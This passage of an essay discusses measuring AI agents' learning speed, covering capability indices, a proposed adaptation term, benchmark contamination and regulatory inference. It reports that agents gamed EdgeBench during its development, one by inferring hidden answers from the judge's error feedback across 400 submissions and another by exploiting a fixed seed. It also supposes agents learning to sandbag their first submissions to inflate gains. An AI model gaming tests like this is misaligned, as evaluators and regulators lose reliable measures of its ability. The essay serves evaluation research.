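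The method has made it possible to measure trends over longer periods. In Ho and colleagues' data, the capability of the leading models grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But a unit on the index has no direct meaning, unlike an hour on METR's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this loss of interpretability as the trade-off for combining many benchmarks.

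The index also describes each model with a single number. This works well on average, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. Many scores come from outside sources, so differences between harnesses remain in the data.

### Whether adaptation tests can be linked

*Messier* (2026) suggests that final scores on agent tests can be linked. It uses agents' results on single tasks to fit a similar scale, taking the most successful harness for each model and benchmark. Its ranking of models broadly agrees with Epoch's, which is encouraging for the method but also points to a problem for measuring adaptation. Prior ability accounts for much of the final scores, so a scale built from them is likely to measure general ability again.

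Putting gains into Epoch's formula wouldn't work either. The formula assumes that better models always score higher, but a gain can shrink as a model improves. Gains can also be negative, which the formula doesn't allow.

A better approach would be to fit the runs with and without experience together:

score without experience = σ(α(C − D))

score with experience = σ(α(C + A − D))

Here A is the amount that experience adds to the system's capability. If α is 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% both give A = 1. The raw gains are 23 and 7 points, but the second system started much closer to the maximum. Defining A this way treats adaptation as separate from starting ability. Zheng and colleagues' results give some support for this separation, since early scores and later growth were associated with different combinations of skills.

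The formula would need one more term for how much there is to learn from each test. Otherwise, a system that took only tests with obvious patterns would look like an excellent learner. A single value of A might also fail to describe a system that learns chess quickly and gets worse at NetHack.

The main obstacle now is a lack of data. Three models ran in the same harness on both EdgeBench and FutureSim: GPT-5.5 in Codex, and GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code. Neither test has a published run without experience for all three. If a few research groups agreed on five or six systems and ran each with and without experience on every new test, they could start a linked scale within a year or two. They would need to choose harnesses carefully, because picking the best one for each test would combine different memory systems under one model's name.

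### Once developers train for the measure

A published trend gives developers a target. They can train on EdgeBench's public tasks, and the Continual Learning Exam offers its data for training.

Earlier exposure to the same or similar tasks could push the trend up or down. A model that has already seen the tasks has less to gain, so its measured learning speed may fall. A model that has practised on similar tasks may get better at using a judge's feedback, which would raise its measured learning speed. This could be a real improvement, but it might not help in a job where feedback is rare and vague.

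A measure of improvement also rewards a bad start. An agent that submits an almost empty file first and its real solution five minutes later will show a large gain. If developers reward a model in training for how much its score rises, it may learn to do this without anyone intending it.

Agents found other shortcuts while ByteDance was still developing EdgeBench. One task was to predict fluid flow behind a cylinder, and the judge reported the size of the error in each case. An agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from those errors. Its table of answers got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best solution that used physics got 0.165. In a walking task that always used the same random seed, another agent received a score of 301.5 from the judge but averaged about 12 over 100 other attempts.

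Both would have looked like very fast learners on a learning curve. ByteDance doesn't count these cases as official results. It also changed or removed the affected tasks, limited the feedback and added hidden seeds. Further training could still make agents better at finding any remaining loopholes.

Comparing scores on unreleased and public tasks can help check whether developers have trained on the public ones. Based on the published averages, Opus 4.8 scored about 56 after 12 hours on the 83 unreleased tasks and 44 on the public ones, while GPT-5.5 scored about 52 and 43. If later models improve mainly on the public tasks, developers have probably trained on those tasks or close imitations. The check would work best if an outside group held the unreleased tasks, since ByteDance also develops models.

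### What a policymaker could infer

A rising trend would be a good reason to retest agents after they have been in use. If newer agents learn faster, the results of a test at release go out of date sooner. An agent that can't find a weakness in a company's software at release might find one after a month of working with it. A regulator could ask developers to test some systems both with and without such experience. Testing both ways would make sense even if learning speed doubled every year instead of every three months.

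The exact rate is a poor basis for predicting when agents will be able to do a particular job. EdgeBench measures two hours of work with frequent feedback, whereas a hospital manager may wait a year to see whether a decision was right. Doubling the learning speed on the benchmark also doesn't mean doubling the economic value or risk.

A sudden change in the trend calls for even more caution. Ho and colleagues created artificial benchmark results to see whether their method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress. With moderate noise, it usually did so within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of the simulations that contained none, so a regulator who used it as an automatic trigger could expect frequent false alarms. Adaptation tests have far less data, so their false alarms would probably be at least as common. Ho and colleagues recommend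 treating such a signal as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

A flat trend wouldn't be reassuring by itself, because learning speed on a fixed set of tasks also stops rising when models start near the maximum score. At that point, agents may be more capable than ever.
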